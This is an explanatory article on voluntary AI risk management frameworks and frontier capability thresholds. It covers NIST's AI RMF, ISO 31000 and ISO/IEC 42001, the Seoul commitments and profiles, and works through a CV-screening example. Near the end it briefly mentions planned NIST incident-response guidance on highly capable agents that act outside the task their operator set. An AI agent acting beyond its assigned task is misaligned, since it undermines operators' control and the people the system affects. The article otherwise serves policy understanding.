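# Voluntary AI risk management frameworks and capability thresholds

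## The basic terms and where the two kinds of document came from

An AI risk management framework is a document that lists the processes and outcomes an organisation should have in place to find, assess and handle the risks of the AI systems it builds or uses. The best known is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. A capability threshold is a stated ability that triggers a specified response, such as stronger safeguards or a halt to development, once a model has it. These thresholds appear mainly in the safety policies of companies that build frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models.

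Both kinds of document bear on a company's decision whether to release a model it has finished training. One question is whether the company has a sound process: whether it tests before release, holds someone senior responsible for the outcome, keeps records and learns from accidents. Another is whether this particular model is too dangerous to release. These questions can have different answers. A company can test carefully, document everything, get the right signatures and still release a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen, because it was willing to accept a high level of danger. A company with almost no process can release a harmless model, such as one that sorts photographs of furniture. An auditor can judge much of the process from the company's files, but judging the danger requires testing the model itself and deciding how much harm is too much.

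The questions are related because a poor process makes test results about danger less trustworthy. But the results of a decent process could still show almost any level of danger.

### Risk, and what a company can do about it

Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are those of whoever applies the standard. On a literal reading, if a company's AI model causes a stranger to fall ill, the illness counts only so far as the company aims to prevent such harm.

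NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) keeps ISO's two-sided view but is more concrete. It defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and it includes harm to individuals, communities, society and the planet. For harmful events, it describes risk as a function of likelihood and severity but does not specify the function. The simplest choice is to multiply the two, but this can hide the difference between likelier, smaller harms and rarer, larger ones. For example, a one in a hundred yearly chance that ten people die and a one in a million yearly chance that 100,000 people die both average 0.1 deaths a year. A company that multiplies will rank these risks as equal, though many people would not. Frontier safety policies exist largely to address the rarer, larger kind.

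The inputs do not have to be numbers. ISO allows likelihood to be objective or subjective, and to be expressed in general words or mathematically, so "unlikely" is a legitimate entry. Companies that build frontier models rely heavily on this flexibility. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, contrasts them with nuclear engineers, who can often use the past failure rates of components. Estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and any numbers in them often come from consulting experts.

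ISO defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk", and NIST adopts this definition word for word. The older ISO vocabulary, Guide 73, defines a "risk management framework" as a set of components that supply the foundations and organisational arrangements for managing risk, such as policies, plans, accountabilities and resources (reproduced in the InterPARES Trust terminology database, *ISO 73, 2009*). Both definitions focus on the organisation, and neither mentions a level of risk. ISO 31000 includes a step for defining risk criteria, but the organisation sets them. NIST states explicitly that the AI RMF does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should be ready to bear.

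Risk treatment is any "process to modify risk". Guide 73 gives a list of options, which BCMpedia's *Risk Treatment*, a glossary entry for business-continuity planners, sets out in full, and it carries over easily to the release of a model. A company can:

- avoid the risk, by not releasing the model
- remove its source, for example by leaving dangerous biology papers out of the training data
- change the likelihood of harm, by training the model to refuse certain requests
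- change the consequences, by giving defenders early access so that they can prepare
- share the risk with others, through contracts or insurance
- retain the risk, by informed decision
- take on more risk, in order to pursue an opportunity.

A company that studies a danger and decides to live with it has treated the risk in the technical sense, so a statement that a company has "treated" its risks does not imply that any of them went down. ISO also cautions that safeguards may not have the effect their designers assumed.

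Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment. Suppose safeguards cut the chance of some accident from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. The one in a thousand is residual, and every release decision is really a decision about a quantity of this kind. NIST wants providers to document it, partly so that users know what they are taking on. (NIST took the definition from Guide 73, which ISO withdrew in November 2023, as the catalogue entry for ISO's *Risk management* (2009) records. Little turns on this. The current vocabulary, ISO 31073, still defines treatment in the same words, which the textbook chapter CAUL OER Collective's *Investigating and managing uncertainty in occupational health and safety* quotes.)

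The AI RMF contains one passage about when to stop. NIST writes that if a system presents unacceptable levels of risk, development and deployment should cease in a safe manner until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. Its examples are imminent significant impacts, severe harms already under way, and the presence of catastrophic risks. The instruction doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe has to be before the risk counts as "present", so two honest companies could make opposite decisions about the same model.

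### A capability threshold, for contrast

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that researches frontier model safety, reproduces a typical threshold from version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps novices, people with only a basic relevant technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. The help must go beyond what they could have got from tools available in 2021. OpenAI's policy is not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

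People can disagree about what "meaningful" and "sufficiently" mean, but the threshold still describes a model. Some models will meet it and others won't, and when one does, the developer has to respond. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure and divides it into two steps. An "enabling capability threshold" identifies an ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. An "acceptable training or deployment threshold" then determines whether the developer can proceed with the safeguards in place. In ISO's terms, the second step is a judgement about residual risk, and the OpenAI example shows that it tends to be much vaguer than the description of the ability.

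### Four kinds of document, and what "voluntary" means for each

Discussions of AI governance tend to lump together voluntary frameworks, certifiable standards, companies' own policies and laws. The word "voluntary" adds to the confusion because it can mean that nobody has a duty to adopt a document, that there is no penalty for not adopting it, or that adopters may choose which parts to follow.

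The AI RMF is voluntary in all of these senses. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to produce it, but NIST offers it as a resource for organisations of any size and sector to apply "in varying degrees and capacities". A firm that adopts only a third of it can truthfully say it uses the framework. ISO 31000 is voluntary in the same senses. ISO describes it as guidelines and states that it cannot be used for certification, though an organisation may compare its own practice with it.

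A certifiable standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, contains requirements that an outside body can check an organisation against before issuing a certificate. Adoption is voluntary in the ordinary sense, because there is no general duty to seek the certificate and the standard carries no penalties. But a firm that wants the certificate has much less freedom to choose among the requirements, since it may not get the certificate if it skips one. A firm may also feel it has little choice about adopting the standard if a large customer refuses to buy from uncertified suppliers.

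A frontier safety framework is a developer's own policy on dangerous capabilities. It is voluntary in a more unusual sense, because the company decides whether to have one, writes its terms, usually judges its own compliance, and can rewrite it. By default, the main consequence of breaking it is embarrassment. The titles of these documents don't indicate what they contain. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy and Microsoft has a Frontier Governance Framework. xAI calls its document a "Risk Management Framework", but it sets quantitative thresholds for xAI's own models and so has little in common with NIST's framework.

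Laws are mandatory for those they cover and normally carry a penalty for violations. But a statute can also draw on the other kinds of document. For example, a legislature may require a company to have a safety policy and follow it, while leaving most of the content to the company.

### Where they came from

The AI RMF descends from general risk management standards that were not about AI. ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, published an early part of the vocabulary in *Risk management* (2002), the first edition of Guide 73. According to Quality Digest's *ISO Publishes New Standard for Effective Risk Management* (2009), ISO published the first ISO 31000 in November 2009, with a companion vocabulary, for organisations of all types and any form of risk. The current edition of ISO 31000 dates from 2018. NIST later issued a public request for information, held three workshops,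 and published a concept paper and two drafts before it released version 1.0 of the AI RMF. The web edition of one chapter, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), now carries a notice that a revised version is in progress.

These origins explain much of what the AI RMF can and cannot do. It was meant to be usable by a hospital, a bank and a software firm, and no single limit on acceptable risk would suit all three.

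Frontier safety frameworks started later in 2023, among a handful of organisations. METR introduced the concept, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI followed with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year. The UK government was also encouraging this work, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* refers to a request that companies publish their safety policies.

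The Frontier Model Forum says that companies with existing risk management policies wrote a second kind of document because conventional approaches may not be adequate for some risks. For these risks, the model must add danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines already offer. The harm must also be severe and large in scale, have a credible path to occurring, and be able to arrive suddenly or be impossible to reverse. The Forum is describing its own members' work, so one would expect it to find that work necessary, but its argument about timing seems sound. An organisation that manages ordinary risks can watch for incidents and correct course. When a harm has never happened and could not be undone, there are no past incidents to learn from, so about the best a developer can do is write down in advance what it would treat as a warning and how it would respond.

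### The Seoul commitments

The practice spread beyond its inventors at the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the opening day the two governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) emphasised that the signatories included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

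Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered commitments. Under the central ones, a company sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them, and gives examples. It also describes how it will keep risks within those thresholds. It develops or deploys a model further only if it assesses that the residual risks would stay below the thresholds. If no mitigation can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

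This text combines the two vocabularies, taking "residual risk" from the ISO tradition and the commitment to stop at a threshold set in advance from the frontier policies. The signatories may define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. The companies keep most of the discretion, since they choose the thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and do the assessing. They may also change their approach if they make the change and their reasons public.

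The commitments contain no penalty and, as one might expect, delivery has been incomplete. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published policies. Ten of them were among the original sixteen; IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai do not appear on METR's list. The count depends on what one accepts as a framework, since the Frontier Model Forum had already referred to more than a dozen in June 2025. METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve policies. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, had welcomed the commitments on the day they were announced and added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

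Governments made a similar promise at Seoul, where 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, including agreement on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without mitigation, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of discussions around the summit in France, reports that several participants had trouble translating between thresholds based on risk levels and thresholds based on capabilities. A capability is easier to test for, but someone still has to estimate how much harm it would lead to, and developers have done this in different ways.

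US states began to legislate on these frameworks in 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with their own framework, which must describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

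## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST wrote the AI RMF for anyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses an AI system, a much wider group than the large frontier developers covered by California's law. NIST defines an AI system as an engineered or machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This includes chatbots and the programs banks use to score loan applications. The first part of the document covers risk terms and the qualities that make a system trustworthy. The second part contains the Core, which lists the outcomes an organisation should achieve if it manages risk well, and a short chapter on adapting the Core to particular settings.

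### Functions, categories and subcategories

NIST groups AI risk management into four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) and divides each function into categories and each category into subcategories. Labels follow this hierarchy, so MEASURE 2.11 is the eleventh subcategory in the second category of the Measure function.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
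|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, roles and accountability for AI risk | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks over time | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides whether to proceed, treats the risks and responds to incidents | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

A subcategory states an outcome and leaves the method open. Under MEASURE 2.11, for example, an organisation evaluates the fairness and bias concerns it identified under Map and documents the results. NIST doesn't specify a metric, the groups to compare or a passing score. Just over half of the 72 subcategories call for documentation, including 15 of the 18 under Map.

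Govern applies to the whole organisation and runs through the other three functions, which a company can apply to one system at a time. NIST expects most users to put Govern in place first, then start on Map and continue to Measure or Manage. It also expects them to repeat these steps, because a system's users, data and surroundings change after launch. NIST acknowledges that using the AI RMF will not by itself create the accountability, culture and incentives that risk management depends on, and that these have to come from senior people in the organisation.

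### Seven characteristics of a trustworthy system

Many of the tests under Measure look for one of seven characteristics that NIST associates with trustworthy AI:

- valid and reliable: the system does the job intended for it, and keeps doing it under the expected conditions of use
- safe: under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it resists attack and copes with unexpected events
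- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for them
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means
- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over information about themselves
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. A tool that gives wrong answers is not much use, even if it protects privacy perfectly.

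The characteristics can also conflict. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which can affect how fairly it treats some groups. NIST says analysis can reveal such a tradeoff but can't settle it, because the answer depends on the values at stake in the setting. It leaves the choice of metrics and their threshold values to human judgement.

### A tool that screens job applicants

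Suppose a retail chain receives 40,000 applications a year for shop jobs. It wants to buy a tool that scores each CV from 0 to 100, so that recruiters read only the highest-scoring applications. NIST sets no format for the records, so the ones described here are what a sensible firm might produce.

The firm does much of the Govern work before it buys a tool. Its lawyers keep a register of the employment and privacy laws in each place where it hires (GOVERN 1.1). The firm charts who is responsible for what (GOVERN 2.1), and an executive signs an approval (GOVERN 2.3). When the firm considers a particular tool, it adds an entry to its inventory of AI systems (GOVERN 1.6) and opens a file on the vendor under its policy for third-party risks (GOVERN 6.1). It also writes a contingency plan in case the vendor's service fails (GOVERN 6.2), which might just be for recruiters to go back to reading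 every application. Finally, it writes down how recruiters and the tool divide the work (GOVERN 3.2), for example that a recruiter may overrule any score and that the tool may never reject anyone without a person reviewing the application.

In the Map function, the firm first writes a statement of purpose (MAP 1.1) that covers which jobs the tool is for, who will use it, which laws apply and what the firm is assuming. Under MAP 2.2, the firm records the tool's limits, such as an inability to properly weigh experience from informal work.

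MAP 2.3, under which the firm documents its scientific case for the tool, is likely to be harder. This includes construct validation, which means checking that a score measures what it is supposed to. If the vendor trained the tool on the chain's past hiring decisions, a high score may indicate that an applicant resembles people the chain used to hire, not that they would do the job well. NIST classes bias from an organisation's existing practices as systemic bias, which it says can arise without prejudice or intent to discriminate.

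The firm then lists possible impacts with the likelihood and magnitude of each (MAP 5.1). Say one entry concerns people with gaps in their employment history, many of whom have been ill or have cared for relatives. The tool might mark them down even when they would do the job just as well. The firm also documents how much risk it will accept (MAP 1.5). It decides that the share of equally suitable applicants the tool forwards to recruiters may differ between groups by at most five percentage points. NIST expects an organisation to know enough by this stage to make a first decision about whether to go ahead.

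In the Measure function, the firm tests whether its worry was justified. Under MEASURE 1.1 it chooses metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and lists what it will not or cannot measure. One important gap is how well the rejected applicants would have performed, since the firm never employed them. The firm brings in assessors who didn't build the tool (MEASURE 1.3) and documents the test data and methods (MEASURE 2.1). The assessors take 4,000 old applications, half with employment gaps and half without, and use groups that experienced recruiters have matched for suitability. The tool forwards 30% of the applicants without gaps and 18% of those with them, a difference of 12 percentage points that is recorded in the test report for MEASURE 2.11. An explanation of how the model works (MEASURE 2.9) shows that the difference arises because the score falls with every month since the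 applicant's last job.

A better result on this test wouldn't prove that the tool was fair. NIST warns that a system can make fairly balanced predictions across demographic groups and still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. An online form that blind applicants can't complete would keep them out of the test data. Complaints may be the only way the firm learns of such a problem. Under MEASURE 3.3, it sets up a way for applicants to report problems and appeal outcomes, which leaves a log.

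Under Manage, the firm decides what to do about the 12-point difference. It documents a plan to mitigate the risk (MANAGE 1.3), and the vendor removes the employment-gap feature and retrains the model. In a second test, the tool forwards 30% of applicants without gaps and 26% of those with them. This four-point difference is within the five-point limit, so the firm records a decision to deploy (MANAGE 1.1). It also documents the residual risk (MANAGE 1.4), which is that about 400 fewer of every 10,000 suitable applicants with gaps reach a recruiter. Finally, the firm writes a procedure for switching the tool off that names who may do so (MANAGE 2.4), writes a plan for monitoring the tool in use (MANAGE 4.1), and keeps a log of incidents and of the notices sent to the people affected (MANAGE 4.3).

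The result depended on the five-point limit, which the firm chose itself. Its files would have been equally complete with a different limit, but at three points the firm would have had to keep working on the tool or give it up, and at 15 the original version would have passed.

### Choosing among the parts, and the Playbook

The retail chain used 24 of the 72 subcategories. It left out MEASURE 2.12, for example, which covers the environmental impact of training and running a model. NIST allows users to select subcategories in this way, and writes that the actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist" and are not necessarily an ordered set of steps.

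NIST's discussion of human oversight illustrates why a single compulsory rule would not suit every AI system. Some systems, such as a model that improves video compression, may need no human oversight, while others may specifically require it. A rule that a person must review each output would be pointless for the first kind of system and might be too weak for the second if the reviewer had only ten seconds per case. Organisations' resources also differ, and NIST acknowledges that small and medium-sized organisations may face different challenges from large ones.

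The disadvantage is that a firm can select subcategories for convenience as easily as for risk. It might do the ones that call for policies, which are easy to write, and skip the ones that call for tests. NIST doesn't designate a minimum set, and no outside body has to approve the selection. Dhiman (2026) notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that the AI RMF comes with no certification, although it is increasingly an expected baseline among US agencies and in procurement. When a supplier says it uses the AI RMF, a customer therefore has to ask which subcategories it applies, and to which systems.

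The AI RMF Playbook, an online companion to the framework, suggests practical actions for achieving the outcomes in the Core. It is also voluntary. Users can draw on its suggestions to write their own guidance, and can send NIST suggestions to share with others. When NIST published version 1.0 of the framework, it planned to update the Playbook frequently and review comments on it twice a year, a much faster schedule than the framework's own. This seems sensible because specific testing methods go out of date much sooner than the general advice to test models.

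### Why NIST kept it neutral

NIST decided at the outset that the AI RMF should apply to any AI technology and any sector, offer a catalogue of outcomes instead of one-size-fits-all requirements, and work under any domestic or international legal regime. Part of the reason is that many sectors already have rules, which a more specific framework could have contradicted. A hospital or a bank, for example, may already have definitions of harm and duties to report it, and NIST tells organisations to follow such requirements.

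A further reason is that one firm may develop an AI system and another deploy it. The developer often doesn't know what its customers will do with the system, and the deployer may not notice risks specific to its own use. Both need to manage risk, and a shared vocabulary helps when one sells to the other. In the screening example, the vendor could use the AI RMF for its model, and the retail chain could use it for hiring.

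The way NIST wrote the document probably had the same effect. More than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. Such a group seems unlikely to agree on, say, the largest acceptable error rate for a hiring tool.

But because the framework is neutral, the retail chain had to decide for itself which groups to compare, how to match applicants for suitability and how large a difference mattered. Thousands of other employers would have to answer the same questions, and some would answer them badly.

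### Profiles

A profile is a version of the AI RMF adapted to one sector, technology or use, and it lets a group of organisations do some of this work once. NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples. A hiring profile could specify which groups employers should compare under MEASURE 2.11 and how many applications they need for a meaningful test. NIST also describes cross-sectoral profiles, which cover technologies or activities that many industries share, such as large language models or cloud services. The Generative AI Profile, which NIST released in July 2024, is one of these. Dhiman reports that others have proposed a profile for AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act with some autonomy.

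NIST also uses "profile" for descriptions that help track progress. A Current Profile describes how an organisation or sector manages AI risk today, and a Target Profile describes the outcomes it wants. The organisation can compare the two to find gaps and plan how to close them. If the retail chain had no way for applicants to appeal, its Current Profile would show nothing under MEASURE 3.3 and its Target Profile would show a working appeals channel. Publishing both profiles would give outsiders a much better idea of an organisation's practice than a statement that it uses the framework.

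NIST prescribes no template for any of these, so profiles can differ greatly in length and detail. Despite its title, the "Cyber AI Profile" that NIST released as a preliminary draft in December 2025 takes its structure from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework rather than the AI RMF, as Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains. The Cybersecurity Framework has six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover), and the draft gives each of their subcategories a proposed priority from 1 to 3, a ranking that the AI RMF Core doesn't have.

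### The Financial Services AI RMF

The financial industry has produced one of the most detailed adaptations of the NIST framework. In February 2026, a partnership led by the US Treasury announced the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. The partnership included executives from more than 100 financial institutions as well as state and federal regulators. According to a summary by the law firm Taft on Mondaq, the document keeps NIST's four functions and lists 230 controls under them. Each control is a specific action for the institution to take, and there are about three, on average, for each of NIST's 72 subcategories.

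The package has four components. An institution first fills in a questionnaire to assess how far it has adopted AI. A matrix then lists the risks and the 230 controls, a guidebook explains how to adopt and implement them, and a reference guide describes each control in more detail, with examples of "effective evidence" that an institution has implemented it. The intended users range from community banks and credit unions to multinational banks, insurers and their suppliers. Like the AI RMF, it is voluntary.

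MEASURE 2.10 is an example of the added detail. In NIST's version, the organisation only examines and documents the privacy risk it identified under Map. The financial version breaks this into numbered controls. Under Measure 2.10.1, the institution initially examines the privacy risks of its AI systems, documents the results, and sets up mechanisms for managing risks and incidents such as data breaches. Under Measure 2.10.3, it establishes procedures for tracking people's consent to the use of their data and handling their requests about it.

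If a bank buys the same screening tool as the retail chain, someone checking control 2.10.1 can ask for the written privacy examination and the procedure for a breach of applicants' data. For 2.10.3, they can ask for the consent records and a log of applicants' requests to see or delete their files. A missing log is a definite finding. Under the original subcategory, the bank could have argued that a paragraph on privacy in its general AI policy was enough.

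Other subcategories become more concrete in the same way. The table pairs three of them with controls from Taft's summary and with a document that a bank might offer as evidence.

| AI RMF subcategory | Financial-services control | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.2: build the characteristics of trustworthy AI into policies and practices | Govern 1.2.3: develop an acceptable-use policy for AI | The policy, with its approval date |
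| GOVERN 6.1: have policies for AI risks from third parties | Govern 6.1.1: set up a process for evaluating and selecting third-party AI, with criteria on security, privacy, due diligence and contracting | A completed assessment of one vendor against those criteria |
| MANAGE 3.1: regularly monitor risks and benefits from third-party resources | Manage 3.1.5: monitor third-party AI risks, including contracts and compliance with them | A dated review of the vendor's performance under its contract |

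The controls are easier to check than the subcategories, but they are still about process. None of the ten that Taft summarises sets a level of risk at which a bank must stop using a system. Taft chose those ten because lawyers can help with them, so some of the other 220 may be more technical. For most banks, the stricter limits will come from financial regulation and employment law, roughly as NIST intended.

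### The revision and the critical-infrastructure profile

Version 1.0 is still the current text, but NIST is revising it. In the web edition of the framework's *Executive Summary*, NIST explains that the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Neither "misinformation" nor "climate change" appears in version 1.0, though MEASURE 2.12 deals with environmental impact. Diversity, however, is the subject of the category GOVERN 3, and MAP 1.2 also calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context.

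For users such as the retail chain, it is unclear whether the guidance on fairness will change. The instruction doesn't mention fairness, but NIST's description of the seventh characteristic includes "concerns for equality and equity". The test for bias in the screening example would stay the same if NIST deleted only the passages on the make-up of teams, but a broader reading of the instruction might also lead NIST to change MEASURE 2.11.

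The version number will give some indication of how much NIST thinks the framework has changed. A minor revision would be 1.1, and only a major one would change the first digit. Separately, NIST had already planned a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028.

In April 2026, NIST also released *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a short plan for a new profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will be for operators who use AI in information technology, the operational technology that runs physical equipment, and industrial control systems. It is meant to direct them to specific risk management practices and then help them state their requirements clearly to developers and suppliers. The systems under consideration include agents that respond to cyberattacks without waiting for a person, software that monitors a plant, and autonomous vehicles.

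In the note, Sheh and Stanley list deterministic behaviour, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among this sector's stringent requirements. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. A system degrades gracefully if it gets worse in steps instead of failing all at once, and it is fail-safe if a fault leaves it in a harmless state. MEASURE 2.6 already calls for a system to "fail safely", but a recruiter can cope with a screening tool that stops working, while the operator of a power station needs to know which valves stay open. The profile also has to suit old equipment and sites that are far apart.

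So far the profile is only a plan and contains no controls. NIST is asking operators for examples of how they use AI, existing policies that need reinterpreting, and points where current guidance is confusing or contradictory. It has set up a community of interest with a mailing list and announced a Slack channel, according to the web page for its *Concept Note*. By the end of September 2026, NIST had not announced a draft of either the profile or the revised framework on its main AI pages.

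Related work has moved faster. NIST invited comments until 6 October 2026 on a "TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems", according to its programme page. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, the activities at the centre of the Measure function. NIST also plans to update its guidance on responding to computer security incidents to cover AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This could give users of MANAGE 4.3 more guidance, particularly since one of the planned documents concerns highly capable agents that act outside the task their operator set.

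### From "AI" to "SI"

Newer federal documents will use different terms, because on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, exempts existing regulations, contracts and historical documents.

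Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. The order's purpose clause praises the abilities of today's frontier systems, but MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order's definition of super intelligence covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, so a program that ranks CVs counts. The order also gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact. The legal definitions stay the same until Congress acts, but Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects the change to create a terminology problem for companies' governance programmes.

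NIST had begun the switch by the next day. Its general topic page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" by name, and the team responsible still calls itself the NIST AI RMF Team. The order does not require NIST to rename version 1.0. The revised version will be a new document, so it may well be called an SI framework. Companies that cite the AI RMF in their policies and contracts would then have to specify which one they mean.

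## ISO/IEC 42001 and what a certificate shows

A supplier that meets ISO/IEC 42001 can show customers a certificate from an outside auditor, whereas one that uses the AI RMF can offer only its own assurance that it does so. ISO/IEC (2023) wrote the standard for organisations of any size that provide or use AI products or services, and Dhiman describes it as the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system.

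A management system is the set of connected elements an organisation uses to establish policies and objectives, and the processes to achieve them. These elements include roles and responsibilities as well as software. Companies have used such systems for decades to manage quality (under ISO 9001) and, more recently, information security (under ISO/IEC 27001). ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause numbers and much of its wording with these standards, so a firm with a security certificate will find most of the structure familiar.

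### The parts of a management system

Suppose the vendor of the CV-screening tool wants a certificate. The table lists the main parts of the management system it needs, the ISO/IEC 42001 clauses that require them, and what the vendor might produce for each.

| Part | Clause | What the vendor might produce |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 4.3 | A statement that the system covers the screening tool and the team that builds it |
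| Policy | 5.2 | A short statement of the vendor's intentions for AI, approved by its chief executive |
| Risk assessment | 6.1.2 and 8.2 | A register of what could go wrong, with likelihoods and consequences |
| Risk treatment | 6.1.3 and 8.3 | A plan that assigns controls to each risk |
| Impact assessment | 6.1.4 and 8.4 | A report on how the tool affects applicants |
| Internal audit | 9.2 | A report by staff from outside the product team |
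| Management review | 9.3 | Minutes of a meeting where senior managers discuss the results |
| Correction | 10.2 | A log of failures, with their causes and the fixes |

Three of the parts appear twice because the vendor plans them under clause 6 and carries them out under clause 8. (Clause 4.1 also makes every applicant decide whether climate change is a relevant issue, a subject that NIST has instructions to remove from the AI RMF.)

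The later parts check the earlier ones. Suppose the vendor's internal auditors review its last ten releases and find that two went out without the bias test the vendor's procedure requires. This is a nonconformity, the standard's term for an unmet requirement. The vendor can run the missing tests, but it must also take corrective action, which means removing the cause so the failure doesn't recur. If engineers could publish a release without anyone seeing the test report, the vendor might change its release software to prevent this. At their next review, senior managers consider whether the fix worked.

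Like the retail chain with its five-point limit, the vendor decides how large a gap between groups to accept. Clause 6.1.1 requires it to have criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, but a large gap that meets those criteria is not a nonconformity. Dhiman notes that the definition of unacceptable risk has to come from the context, a contract or the law.

ISO/IEC 42001 is less inward-looking than ISO 31000 in that its impact assessment covers effects on individuals, groups and societies. Harm the system does to people outside the firm therefore counts even if the firm's objectives don't mention them.

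If a firm limits the scope of its management system to one division, then under the standard "organization" means that division and "top management" means the people who run it. A conglomerate could therefore get a certificate for its customer-service software while its research laboratory had no AI management system.

### Annex A and the statement of applicability

A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a test, an access rule or a review. Annex A of the standard contains 38 controls under nine objectives. The online guide *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)* lists the subjects of these objectives as policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and third parties. Annex B explains how to implement the controls.

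A firm does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It chooses controls to treat the risks it has found, then compares them with Annex A to make sure it hasn't missed a necessary one, as Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* sets out. It can also add controls of its own. The firm then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. For example, a vendor that builds everything itself might exclude a control on suppliers and explain why.

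ISO/IEC 42001 is stricter than the AI RMF about what a firm can leave out. A firm that wants a certificate must give a reason for every Annex A control it leaves out, and it can't leave out any of the requirements in clauses 4 to 10. Under the AI RMF, the retail chain could leave out 48 of NIST's 72 subcategories without telling anyone why.

The statement of applicability depends on the risk assessment. The firm has to record every risk it has identified and the controls that address it. If the firm fails to identify a risk, the statement can still look complete.

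### How it differs from ISO/IEC 23894 and the AI RMF

ISO/IEC 23894, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, is guidance, so an auditor can't certify a firm against it. Dhiman describes it as an adaptation to AI of ISO 31000, which is also guidance. Auditors can't certify a firm against the AI RMF and its list of outcomes either, for the same reason.

A firm can use ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST AI RMF together. ISO and IEC left specific guidance on management processes out of ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiable standard, and expect firms to combine it with accepted frameworks, other standards and their own experience. The vendor might follow ISO/IEC 23894 when it designs the risk assessment that clause 6.1.2 requires, and use the Measure function of the AI RMF to decide what to test. NIST has published tables that match its framework to international standards, which makes them easier to combine.

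None of the three lists dangerous abilities for AI models, possibly because of how standards bodies work. They proceed by consensus and update a standard only every few years, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025). A list that experts agreed on in 2023 would already look dated.

### How a certification audit works

Private certification bodies, not ISO, audit companies and award certificates. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The audited company usually pays its certifier, so rules on impartiality and conflicts of interest are especially important.

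The vendor and the certifier first agree on the scope of the certificate. The certifier works out how much time the audit needs, chooses auditors who know enough about AI to do it, and then carries out the initial audit in two stages.

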